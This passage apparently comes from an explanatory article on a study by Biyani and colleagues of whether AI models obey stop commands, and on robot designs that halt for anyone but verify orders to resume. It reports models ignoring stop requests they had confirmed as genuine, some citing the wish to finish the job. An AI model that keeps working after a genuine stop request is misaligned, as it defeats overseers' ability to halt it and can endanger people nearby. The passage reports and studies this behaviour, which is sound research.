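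Models sometimes failed to comply even after confirming that a request was genuine. These cases made up about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in recordings of real developers' work. Some models gave finishing the job as their reason. The tests used only text and carried out no commands, and Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to prevent a stop request from being sent.

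Obeying a fake stop command counts as a failure for a software agent, but it usually delays a robot moving among people by only a few seconds. Ignoring a real one could kill someone. The robot can therefore stop when anyone tells it to, and check identity only for orders to start again or change the job. The visitor could then stop the pallet in the aisle, but only the supervisor's verified command could send it on to dock 4.
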